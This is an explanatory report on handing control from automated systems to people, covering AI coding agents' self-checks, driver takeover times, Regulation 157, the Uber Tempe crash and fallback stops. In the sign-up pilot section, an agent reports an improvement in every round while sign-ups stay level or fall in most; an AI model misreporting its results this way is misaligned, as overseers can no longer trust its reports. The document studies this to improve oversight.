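The agents checked their first solution in 99.53% of cases without being told to. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks found only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors that their checks found.

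These figures may slightly overstate the agents' ability to detect errors, because the labelling counted an error as detected whenever the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent at first overlooked it. So most of the missed errors arose because the agents chose tests that did not expose the fault, rather than because they misread the results. The labels also contain mistakes. On 20 attempts that people had checked by hand, the three labelling models were right between 77% and 87% of the time.

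### How much a pass or an error signal is worth

Bayes' rule shows how these rates fit together. Let p be the share of first solutions that are correct. A correct solution passed the agent's checks 90.25% of the time. A wrong one passed about 38.57% of the time, since the checks exposed the other 61.43%. The chance that a solution is correct, given that it passed, is therefore

0.9025p / (0.9025p + 0.3857(1 − p))

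Setting this equal to 0.5152 and solving for p gives 0.312, so about 31% of the first solutions must have been correct. The average from the official tests was 31.93%. The small difference is unsurprising because the published rates are averages over ten models and a few checks gave no usable result.

For 100 first solutions, the numbers work out roughly as follows.

| | The check shows an error | The check passes | Total |
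|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Wrong solution | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

A pass is weak evidence that a solution is right here, because more than two thirds of the solutions were wrong. Even a check that catches most of the errors passes about as many wrong solutions as right ones.

Suppose we run the same checks on an agent whose first solutions are correct 80% of the time. Of 100 solutions, 72 correct ones and 8 wrong ones would pass, so a pass would be right about 90% of the time. The checks would report errors in about 12 wrong solutions and 8 correct ones, so an error signal would be right only about 61% of the time.

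| Share of first solutions that are correct | A pass is right | An error signal is right |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 51% | 93% |
| 62% | 79% | 79% |
| 80% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 98% | 25% |

Based on the study, an agent's error signal is more reliable than its silence if the agent is usually wrong on the first try, but less reliable once the agent is right more than about 62% of the time. The same agent can be on either side of that threshold, depending on the task. The shop's agent may get 95% of address corrections right but far fewer database migrations. At 95%, three in four of its error signals would be false.

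An error signal still shifts the odds more than a pass does. It multiplies the odds that a solution is wrong by 0.6143 / 0.0975, or about 6.3, however good the agent is. A pass multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by only 0.9025 / 0.3857, or about 2.3. If 80% of solutions are correct, an error signal raises the chance that a solution is wrong from 20% to 61%, while a pass raises the chance that it is right from 80% to 90%. An error signal is therefore worth investigating, but it isn't proof of a fault. After a pass, the risk of error is still 10%, and for an action that could do €1,000 of damage, the agent should ask the attentive owner whenever the risk is above 0.56%.

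The 80% and 95% rows use the ten agents' average checking rates, but Luo and colleagues' results suggest that a better agent might not check its work as well. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, got 12% of its first solutions right, and its checks exposed 70% of the wrong ones. GPT-5.5 got 49% right, but its checks exposed only half of its errors. Stronger models probably make fewer of the obvious mistakes that any test would reveal, so their remaining mistakes are harder to find. At GPT-5.5's checking rates, an agent that got 80% of its solutions right would be correct on 88% of those that passed its checks and wrong on 59% of those it flagged.

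GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of the errors that its checks exposed, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B. On average, about half of the exposed errors remained at the end of the task. In some of these cases, the agent presumably wrongly concluded that it had fixed the problem. When it can see that the test still fails, it has the best grounds for a takeover request, because it has evidence of a fault from outside the model and has already tried to fix it.

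### Measuring the result outside the agent's reach

For some goals, the agent has no test to run. Whether a new web page will bring in more customers depends on how customers respond, which the agent cannot determine from the page's files. In a small pilot in Park and Choi's *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent edited a web application's sign-up pages to increase sign-ups from simulated users. The simulated users' behaviour depended on whether the page had a clear button, how large the button was, how many steps the sign-up took and how long the text was.

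The agent ran on a separate network from the simulator. Before every run, the researchers confirmed that it couldn't fetch a secret text from the simulator's side. Each run had six rounds. In every round the agent proposed a change, and one of three judges accepted or rejected it. The table shows averages over three runs for each judge. Sign-ups started at 33.3.

| Who decided whether to keep a change | Harmful or useless changes kept | Helpful changes kept | Sign-ups at the end |
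|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count of sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds of the experiment, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. In one run that relied on the agent's own verdict, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer testimonials and similar material and reported three more improvements, but sign-ups ended at 91.

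The stronger model had instructions to be critical and reject changes by default, and a warning that decorative additions can hurt. It still approved a restyled page header with a list of benefits, after which sign-ups fell by 23. Its reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design, but it could not learn from the files how these users would react. When Park and Choi gave the same model a task with visible requirements, such as an e-mail field and between 40 and 80 words of text, it made no errors, though the agent's own verdict was still wrong in half of the rounds.

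The pilot has serious limits. It used one agent model, one judge model and three runs for each arrangement. The simulator's error rate was zero by definition, because the same count was used both to judge the changes and to check those judgments. Real sign-ups also fluctuate from day to day, while the simulated ones respond to each change without noise. Park and Choi redefined their main measure after drafting their plan. The draft counted only changes with exactly zero effect as errors, and by that definition none of the three judges made any errors.

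Another possible objection is that Park and Choi wrote the simulator, so they decided that plausible changes would often fail. They reply that real experiments show the same pattern, and cite reports that around two thirds of the ideas experts find plausible either don't improve the metrics or make them worse. These reports support the direction of the result but not its size.

Even a fully independent measurement can track the wrong thing. The agent once proposed removing the step where new users confirm their e-mail address. The stronger model rejected this because it would only add unverified accounts. The simulator counted seven more sign-ups without that step, so the pilot recorded the rejection as a mistake, though many shop owners would agree with the stronger model.

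### Training agents to check their work

These results come from models without special training in checking, and Luo and colleagues show that training can help. They let a smaller model work until it had a first complete solution, then had GLM-5.2, a stronger model, take over with the same files and record. GLM-5.2 tested the solution, repaired it if necessary and tested it again. The researchers kept only the attempts that passed the official tests and trained the smaller model to imitate GLM-5.2's part.

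| Model | Tasks solved before training | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59% | 36.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44% | 63.30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20% | 49.81% |

The more common method, imitating the stronger model's work from start to finish, raised scores by only 1 to 9 points on the same tasks. It also lowered scores by 6 to 26 points on SWE-bench Verified, which was not part of the training. The new method's effect there ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. The benefit probably comes from practising on the smaller model's own mistakes, since a stronger model makes different ones.

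This is good evidence that agents can learn to finish more tasks, but weaker evidence about when a user should step in. Of the average gain of 12.7 points, 5.5 came from better first solutions and 7.2 from later steps, which combine finding errors with repairing them. To decide whether to trust a finished task, a user needs to know what share of the remaining failures the trained agent reports. By Bayes' rule, a higher success rate makes a pass more reliable but an error signal less reliable. The training also relied on an external check, the official tests, to select the examples the model learned from.

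### Persuasive results and shared errors

An agent that has made a mistake can write a fluent summary of why its solution works, which may convince the person or model reviewing it, whereas an iced-up pitot probe only gives a wrong number. One defence is to keep the summary from the reviewer. For example, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the classifier that decides whether an action may go ahead ignores the agent's explanations.

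Removing the explanations solves only part of the problem. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the reviewers saw only the task and the finished patch, with no argument from the agent that wrote it, and they were still far too confident. Tidy code that does something close to what the task asked can be persuasive by itself, and language models are very good at producing such code, even when it is wrong.

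A reviewer built on the same model as the agent can also fail from the same cause, as the A330's three probes did, and may misread "duplicate customer" just as the agent did. Kaddour and colleagues used the same model for both roles throughout their main experiment, so we can't tell from it how much a reviewer built on a different model would help.

Their smaller test, on 25 tasks, suggests that using another company's model as the judge does not guarantee an accurate estimate. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both models favored GPT's patches, perhaps partly because GPT solved more tasks, but all the estimates were too high. When the three models predicted the results before starting work, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they were told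 to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. In either case, an owner who proceeded whenever all three models agreed would have been wrong most of the time.

A second model is more likely to help if it gets different evidence. In the shop's case, it could receive the owner's original message and a list of the deleted customers, without the agent's summary or query. It might then notice that two of the deleted "duplicates" had different first names and birthdays. If it misread "duplicate" as the agent did, it would still approve the list. The owner could prevent that only by writing down, before the agent starts, what counts as the same customer.

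## Giving the person enough time to take over

A handover can fail even if the car, robot or agent requests help at the right moment, because the person may have too little time to take over. Researchers have timed takeovers by drivers far more often than by pilots, technicians or software users.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The 520 mean takeover times from these experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects the time they chose to take more than the time they needed.

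Zhang and colleagues analysed the results in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. These comparisons give the best evidence of cause because the other conditions stay the same, but only 4 to 17 experiments were available for each factor. Second, they correlated the features of all the experiments with mean takeover time, although experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. Third, they fitted a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect separately and allows for some experiments having slower drivers overall.

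The table shows the results of the paired comparisons and the model. The model's baseline is a driver using Level 3 or higher automation in an urgent situation, who is alerted by a sound, is doing a visual task without holding a device, and has no other traffic to consider. This driver takes over in 2.15 seconds on average.

| What changes | Paired comparisons | Model's mean takeover time |
|---|---|---|
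| More time, or a less urgent situation | 1.35 s slower | from 2.15 to 3.43 s |
| A device in the driver's hands | 1.33 s slower | from 2.15 to 2.71 s |
| Other traffic to consider | 0.49 s slower | from 2.15 to 2.58 s |
| A visual task with free hands | 0.29 s slower | from 1.95 to 2.15 s |
| A sound, not just a visual signal | 1.41 s faster | from 2.66 to 2.15 s |
| Vibration | 1.41 s faster than a visual signal alone | from 2.15 to 1.80 s when added to a sound |
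| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster | not in the model |

The paired figures for traffic, sound and vibration come from five or fewer experiments each. The effects in the model multiply, with holding a device adding 26% to takeover time and traffic adding 20%, so a driver holding a phone in traffic needs about 3.25 seconds.

Drivers with more time take over later, mostly because they use that time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. In several experiments, drivers who responded quickly under time pressure also braked or steered dangerously hard, so a short takeover time in an urgent situation doesn't mean that the driver coped well. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for a low mean takeover time.

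People take over much faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 experiments, each participant went through several conditions, so many of the takeover times come from people who had already taken over a few minutes earlier. An owner whose car makes its first request after three months will probably be slower. Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

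Average takeover times also leave out requests that drivers never responded to. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), drivers took over in 2.5 seconds on average during a visual search task and 2.8 seconds while entering a destination, but they missed 18 requests, 15 with a head-down display and 3 with a head-up display.

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds and an overall average of 1.14 seconds. That is less than half the average in the meta-analysis, but the people driving were test drivers whose job was to watch the road. We can learn little from their times about a Level 3 driver who is reading. The real-traffic study in which all drivers had switched the automation off within 10 seconds is closer to ordinary use.

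### Against one fixed time budget

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues argue that no single number can suit every driver and situation. They list 11 studies that recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. Eight of the 11 recommend the longest time they tested, or longer, so they can't show whether more time would have been better.

Liang and colleagues propose a budget that the car works out each time:

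time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver extra time to complete the manoeuvre and protects them if the prediction is wrong. In the studies Liang and colleagues list, the average takeover time is 2.65 seconds and the average buffer is 6.00, for a total budget of nearly nine seconds. If the budget is long, the driver may get the request well before anything is visible and take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues expect the outcome to improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse, but they present this as a hypothesis and have not fitted the curve to data.

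An adaptive budget also can't exceed the warning the sensors provide. Regulation 157 requires a car approved for 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. At that speed, the car covers 150 metres in 4.2 seconds. If it first detects a stationary obstacle at that distance, it can't give the driver seven seconds unless it slows down, so it has to be able to brake for the obstacle without the driver. Longer budgets are realistic for events the car can predict, such as a motorway exit or roadworks marked on a map.

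### Moving the wheel before understanding the road

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, but drivers need longer to steer steadily and understand the traffic. In the 2014 simulator study *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automated driving ended.

Lu, Coster and de Winter measured understanding separately in their 2017 study *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars where they remembered them and judged their speeds relative to their own car. Their placements improved little once clips were longer than 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

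| What the driver can do | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Make a first deliberate input | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Know where the surrounding cars are | 7 to 12 seconds |
| Judge how fast those cars are moving | 20 seconds or more |
| Steer steadily again | 35 to 40 seconds |

These figures come from different experiments, so they don't form a timeline for any one driver. But they suggest that a driver can take control several seconds before knowing whether the next lane is free. The driver needs that information if the car asks for a takeover because its lane is blocked.

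A driver's claim to be ready doesn't reliably show that they can take over. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) imagines a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at the roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready". The driver may have understood the scene or only done what the car asked, and the answer may express confidence in the car more than an ability to drive it. Asking which lane is open would reveal more, but it would take time and attention that the driver needs for the manoeuvre.

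### The slow drivers behind the average

Takeover times have a long tail. Nobody responds in less than a fraction of a second, but a few people take many seconds. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose takeover times are log-normal with a mean m of 3 seconds and a standard deviation s of 2 seconds. The mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the logarithms are then

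σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1 + 4/9) ≈ 0.368, so σ ≈ 0.606

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.099 − 0.184 = 0.915

The share of drivers who miss a budget of T seconds is 1 − Φ((ln T − μ)/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a budget of 5 seconds, that value is (1.609 − 0.915)/0.606 ≈ 1.15, so about 13% of drivers take longer than 5 seconds. The next table repeats the calculation for a group with the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1 second.

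| Time budget | Drivers who miss it (mean 3 s, standard deviation 2 s) | Drivers who miss it (mean 3 s, standard deviation 1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 13% | 4% |
| 7 seconds | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 1.1% | 0.005% |

Half the drivers in the first group take over within 2.5 seconds, but one in a thousand needs more than 16 seconds. A designer who knew only the mean would treat the two groups alike, even though the first has about 200 times as many late drivers as the second with a 10-second budget.

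Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore also tend to make takeover times vary more, so a constant safety margin protects fewer drivers in those conditions. The meta-analysis also reports a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but this can't be used to set the margin because it measures variation among 520 group means, not among individual drivers. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that their data can't show which time budget is safe.

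### The timing rules in Regulation 157

The United Nations text of Regulation 157 says that a transition demand must leave "sufficient time" for a safe return to manual driving, without defining that as a number of seconds. It does set limits on what the car does after the demand begins:

| Time since the demand began | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A visual signal appears with a sound, a vibration or both. Films and other non-driving content on the car's own screens stop. |
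| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes more intense and, in a moving car, includes a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, the car may start a manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. |

The instruction must include a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down, but normally may not stop. If a severe failure occurs, the car can begin the stopping manoeuvre at once instead of waiting 10 seconds.

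These rules fit the experimental evidence fairly well. Darkening the screens removes the visual task, but the driver may still be holding a phone. A signal the driver can feel should help someone wearing headphones. In the invented distribution with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, about 1 driver in 90 would still not have taken over after 10 seconds. Most of the others would have made an input, but many would still be misjudging the speed of the cars around them.

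The Regulation is meant to prevent a driver from switching the system off by accident. During a takeover demand, the car can hand over control when the driver takes hold of the wheel, but only if it also detects that the driver is attentive. Looking at the road or into the mirrors counts as attentive. This check is a sensible minimum, but it can't show that the driver has understood what they see.

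### The delays that autopilot tests assume

Aviation authorities also had to decide how quickly a person can react when automation fails. The FAA's guidance on approving airliner autopilots, Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, sets how long test pilots wait before correcting a simulated failure, and the aircraft has to stay safe during that delay. In climb, cruise and descent, they wait three seconds after a pilot would recognise the need to act. During manoeuvres and on the approach they wait one second, and in the last part of a landing they may act at once.

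The delays are shorter close to the ground because the guidance assumes that pilots are watching the autopilot carefully there. They start when the pilot recognises the problem, so they exclude the time needed to notice it. A driver absorbed in a film, by contrast, has to notice the problem within the time budget. A fast response can also be wrong, as when the pilots of Air France 447 raised the nose within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting.

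### Why people who only watch lose readiness

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise a machine gradually become less able to take over from it. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually includes stepping in when something goes wrong. But manual skills fade without practice, and even motivated people lose focus after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens.

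Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm does not have that time.

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a company relies on such a supervisor. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The safety operator at the wheel was supposed to watch the road and step in. According to the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact.

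The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, it had determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking because they worried about false alarms. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator turned the wheel just before the impact and braked afterward.

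The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had not dealt adequately with automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and added a system that monitored operators in real time.

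The 5.6 seconds would probably have been enough for an attentive operator to avoid the crash or at least make it less severe. A takeover request at the first detection could have given a distracted operator a chance, but the software had not yet recognised that anything was wrong. Uber relied on the operator to detect such faults, but months of mostly uneventful driving had taught the operator to expect that little would happen.

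Better displays may help before a fault occurs. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested interfaces for silent failures, in which the car gives no warning. The interfaces affected takeovers mostly through drivers' awareness of the situation, so they probably helped drivers notice the problem themselves.

### Checking that the driver could respond

A Level 3 car must keep checking that the driver is available, even before a problem arises. Regulation 157 requires it to find at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. If it can't, it must immediately give a distinctive warning and issue a transition demand within 15 seconds.

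Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has registered two signs that the driver is available. The car could take 30 seconds to conclude that the driver is unavailable, warn the driver for 15 seconds, then demand a takeover and wait another 10 seconds before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. It can do this only because the system is still driving competently, so the car has to check the driver's availability while nothing is wrong.

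Liang and colleagues rate steering and pedal sensors as widely validated predictors of takeover time. They classify camera-based measures of where the driver is looking as still emerging, because poor light or an obstructed view can disrupt them. Heart-rate monitors and similar devices are also at an early stage, and they react to movement as well as to the driver's mental state. All these measures are better at detecting an absent or sleeping driver than one who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

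### When an agent's time budget is short

An agent has a short time budget when it is repairing a live system or a process it started is still running. Suppose the online shop's database agent notices at night that a faulty import is writing 300 megabytes a minute to a disk with 12 gigabytes free. The disk will be full in 40 minutes, and the shop will stop taking orders. If the owner needs 15 minutes to see the message, 20 to understand the problem and 10 to fix it, she will be five minutes too late.

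The agent could have asked when 20 gigabytes were free, which would have given her 67 minutes. It could also slow the import to 100 megabytes a minute, which would extend the 40 minutes to 120. Regulation 157 likewise lets a car slow down while it waits for the driver, which gives the driver more time without the car having to stop.

People who are already watching an agent are also slow to intervene. In a user study in *Task-State Governance* (2026), participants watched replayed runs of a computer-use agent. They took a median of 65.7 seconds to intervene with a conversational interface and 85.3 seconds with one designed for controlling and recovering tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 13 more actions in 65.7 seconds. A request is therefore of little use if the agent continues the risky part of its work, so the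 software should pause that part as soon as the agent sends the request.

### Coming back to a long run

When an agent can safely wait, the user's main difficulty is catching up. Someone who returns after two hours has to find out what the agent did, what it assumed and why it stopped.

Users find it hard to stay informed while an agent works. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. The users often couldn't tell whether a task would take seconds or an hour. Ten of them often watched the agent for errors, but this felt like wasted time, and they mostly still couldn't follow its reasoning. Eleven switched to other work, and seven also mentioned their phones or social media. When they switched away, they lost the context they needed when they came back.

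Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own that reads the run and points out decisions the agent has made without asking. Sixteen people tried it while they made a web application or a video. They switched away less and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but reported a higher mental workload. Filling the wait this way helps users keep some of the context, but it takes more of their attention.

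Checking a run afterwards is also unreliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people run three tasks at once with a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In ten of the twelve attempts at that task without time or technical problems, the person and the agent together got the answer wrong. In another task, ordering a pizza, a participant believed a log entry that listed three items as added to the basket, although the basket held only two.

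A further study with 12 people tested a new interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it but were not noticeably more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A handover message that describes a sensible process may therefore reassure the reader more than it informs them.

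More detail doesn't solve this by itself. *HANSEL* (2026) warns that full records of what an agent did can overwhelm ordinary users. Better tools for searching these records help with some questions. In a test with eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) helped them answer questions about how the agent had spent its time 59 seconds faster, and questions about the files it had produced 74 seconds faster. Its results for the other three types of question were not statistically significant.

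### What notes save the next worker

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured the effect of missing context directly, but for work handed over from one agent to another. The study interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks. Another agent then continued from the same files, with either nothing else, the full record of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields. The successors came from three model families. The table gives the median number of steps they needed (each action and each result counts as one step) and the share of tasks they solved.

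| Information beyond the task itself | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files alone | 99 steps, 46% solved | 49 steps, 43% solved | 175 steps, 34% solved |
| Full record | 41 steps, 52% solved | 21 steps, 49% solved | 73 steps, 49% solved |
| Summary | 53 steps, 51% solved | 33 steps, 44% solved | 123 steps, 44% solved |
| Structured note | 55 steps, 51% solved | 39 steps, 44% solved | 125 steps, 45% solved |

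Any information about the earlier work saved steps. The gains in solved tasks were smaller, and for the summaries and notes they were statistically significant only with Devstral. Successors that had only the files needed the most steps when the first agent had already seen a test fail and edited the code in response. The files show the edit but not the failed test that prompted it.

The full record saved the most steps, but it suits a model better than a person. The typical starting text was 87,000 characters with the full record, 10,000 with a structured note and 7,200 with neither. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, a person would need about 55 minutes to read the record and two minutes to read the note. People probably lose much more than agents when a handover leaves them only the full record, though KC and Budathoki didn't test this.

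Notes can also mislead. With Gemma, successors that received notes did slightly worse on unfinished tasks than those that had only the files. KC and Budathoki point out that a note may omit crucial evidence or a successor may trust it too much. They instructed the successors to treat every note as historical evidence and to check the files themselves.

### What a handover message should contain

KC and Budathoki's structured note has fields for changed files, test results, uncertainty, what to verify and what may need undoing. A person also needs to know what to decide and by when. In the example below, the shop's agent was copying customer addresses to a new table overnight and stopped because some were missing.

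| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision and its deadline | Repair the address copy or cancel it before 07:00, when the shop switches to the new table. |
| The current state | The copy stopped at 02:14. Nothing is running, and the shop still uses the old table. |
| What has changed | The new table contains 10,198 addresses. The old table is unchanged. |
| The evidence | The database counts 10,240 addresses in the old table, so 42 are missing. A second attempt gave the same result. |
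| Assumptions and open questions | The copy assumed that every address has a postcode. Nobody has checked whether the 42 lack one. |
| How to undo it | Cancel the 07:00 switch and delete the new table. Nothing else uses it yet. |
| Where to look first | The attached list of the 42 customers. |

The message gives the decision first because the owner may have only a minute, much as a car shows a picture of hands on a wheel before it explains the roadworks. The cause should still be included, but it can come later. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover requests that also indicate where the danger is don't shorten the mean takeover time, but they note that such requests might still improve the takeover itself. Likewise, knowing about the postcodes may not help the owner respond faster, but it makes her less likely to make the wrong repair.

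The agent's software can write some of these entries without the model. In KC and Budathoki's notes, the list of changed files and the latest test command came from the logs, and the agent wrote the parts that required judgement. The shop's database can likewise supply the counts of 10,240 and 10,198, so that they don't depend on how the agent understood the task.

The message should not explain at length why the agent's approach was sensible, because reviewers in studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used such explanations to justify accepting wrong answers. It can link to the full record for anyone who wants it.

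The shop can test its messages the way researchers test takeover requests. The owner could give colleagues an old message and time how long they take to do anything and how long they take to choose the right action. If they have to open the full record before deciding, the message is missing something. When she sets the deadline for the agent to ask, the slowest colleagues' times matter more than the average.

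## Choosing what the system does when nobody answers

Even a well-written request can go unanswered because the owner is asleep, the driver has fainted, or the message never arrived. The designer has to choose the fallback in advance, and the main options differ in how much of the system must still work to carry them out.

| Fallback | Example | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
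| Stop at once | A robot arm cuts the power to its motors | The brakes | It stops in a bad place |
| Stop somewhere safer | A car moves to the hard shoulder | Sensors, steering and the software that picks the place | The move itself does harm |
| Continue in a reduced mode | A car slows down in drizzle | Most of the system | Conditions get worse while it carries on |
| Finish on a backup | An airliner lands on its remaining autopilots | A second complete system | The backup has the same fault |

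### The minimum risk manoeuvre in Regulation 157

If the driver of a Level 3 car hasn't responded within ten seconds of a takeover request, the car begins what Regulation 157 calls a minimum risk manoeuvre and brings itself to a stop. It can begin sooner after a severe failure, such as a control unit that stops working, failing brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The manufacturer has to declare which failures count as severe.

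The United Nations text requires the car to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², which is firm braking but below the Regulation's threshold for an emergency. The car may brake harder for a moment to jolt the driver into responding, or throughout if the failure is severe. A car at 130 km/h that doesn't slow down while it waits for the driver covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, then needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop at that rate. The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and only a person can move the car again. The driver has to restart the car to turn the system back on.

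A car that stops on a motorway endangers everyone behind it. The UK government accepted this in its 2021 assessment and called the manoeuvre the final option. It proposed making drivers legally responsible for answering a transition demand. That might work on a driver who is engrossed in a film, but not on one who has lost consciousness.

The amended Regulation deals with the objection better. The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes, as cars approved for more than 60 km/h can. In an ordinary lane change, the car should not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s², but during the fallback the limit rises to 3.7 m/s², which allows more disturbance to other drivers to get the car out of traffic. A car that has lost the sensors it needs to change lanes will still stop in its own lane.

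### When there is no driver to call

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles. It defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle must aim to reach that state when it gets to the edge of its operational design domain, when a failure prevents it from driving, or after an accident. The braking limit is 4 m/s², and the vehicle should stop in the safest place that the traffic and the road allow.

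A remote operator is not allowed to drive the vehicle. But once it has stopped, the operator can ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, if it still can.

The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks "or/and" an operator confirm that the cause is gone. The wording seems to allow a self-check alone. That is reasonable if fog had blinded a sensor, but much less so if the vehicle stopped because of an error that its self-check can't detect.

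*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment for cars that park themselves, also lets a car continue after a brief positioning error makes it appear to have left its domain, once it has confirmed its position. The amendment covers only parking at up to 30 km/h, but a similar rule would have suited the Pony.ai car, which shut itself down because of a rounding error in its location data.

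The UN rules adopted in June 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible outcomes. In a paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place, because it did not define one. A stop just past a blind bend could therefore go unreported.

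In cities, such stops also get in other people's way. According to the California State Assembly, San Francisco's transportation authority complained in January 2023 that driverless cars had blocked traffic lanes for anything from minutes to hours. A power cut in December 2025 left Waymo cars standing on the city's roads. A 2024 California law lets emergency officials move a stopped vehicle or direct it to move.

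### Three ways to stop a robot arm

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. In most industrial arms, the motor supply also holds the brakes open, so springs clamp them when the power is cut. The arm may swerve off its path, and frequent category 0 stops wear out the brakes, but the stop doesn't depend on the software that moves the arm.

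In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm under control, and the power goes off once the arm is still. This is gentler than cutting the power immediately and keeps the arm on its path, but it requires the motors and their controller to work. Many robots therefore have a separate safety controller that cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the arm hasn't stopped.

A category 2 stop slows the arm in the same way but leaves the power on, so work can resume quickly. A separate monitor checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves. An emergency stop button must trigger category 0 or 1, because someone who has pressed it shouldn't have to rely on a powered motor to hold the arm in place.

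### Finishing a landing after a failure

An airliner a few seconds from the runway can't stop, and in thick fog its pilots may see too little to land by hand. Aviation rules therefore distinguish two kinds of automatic landing system. After one failure, a fail-passive system leaves the aircraft steady and in trim but hands control to the pilots, who land or climb away, while a fail-operational system completes the landing with the parts that still work.

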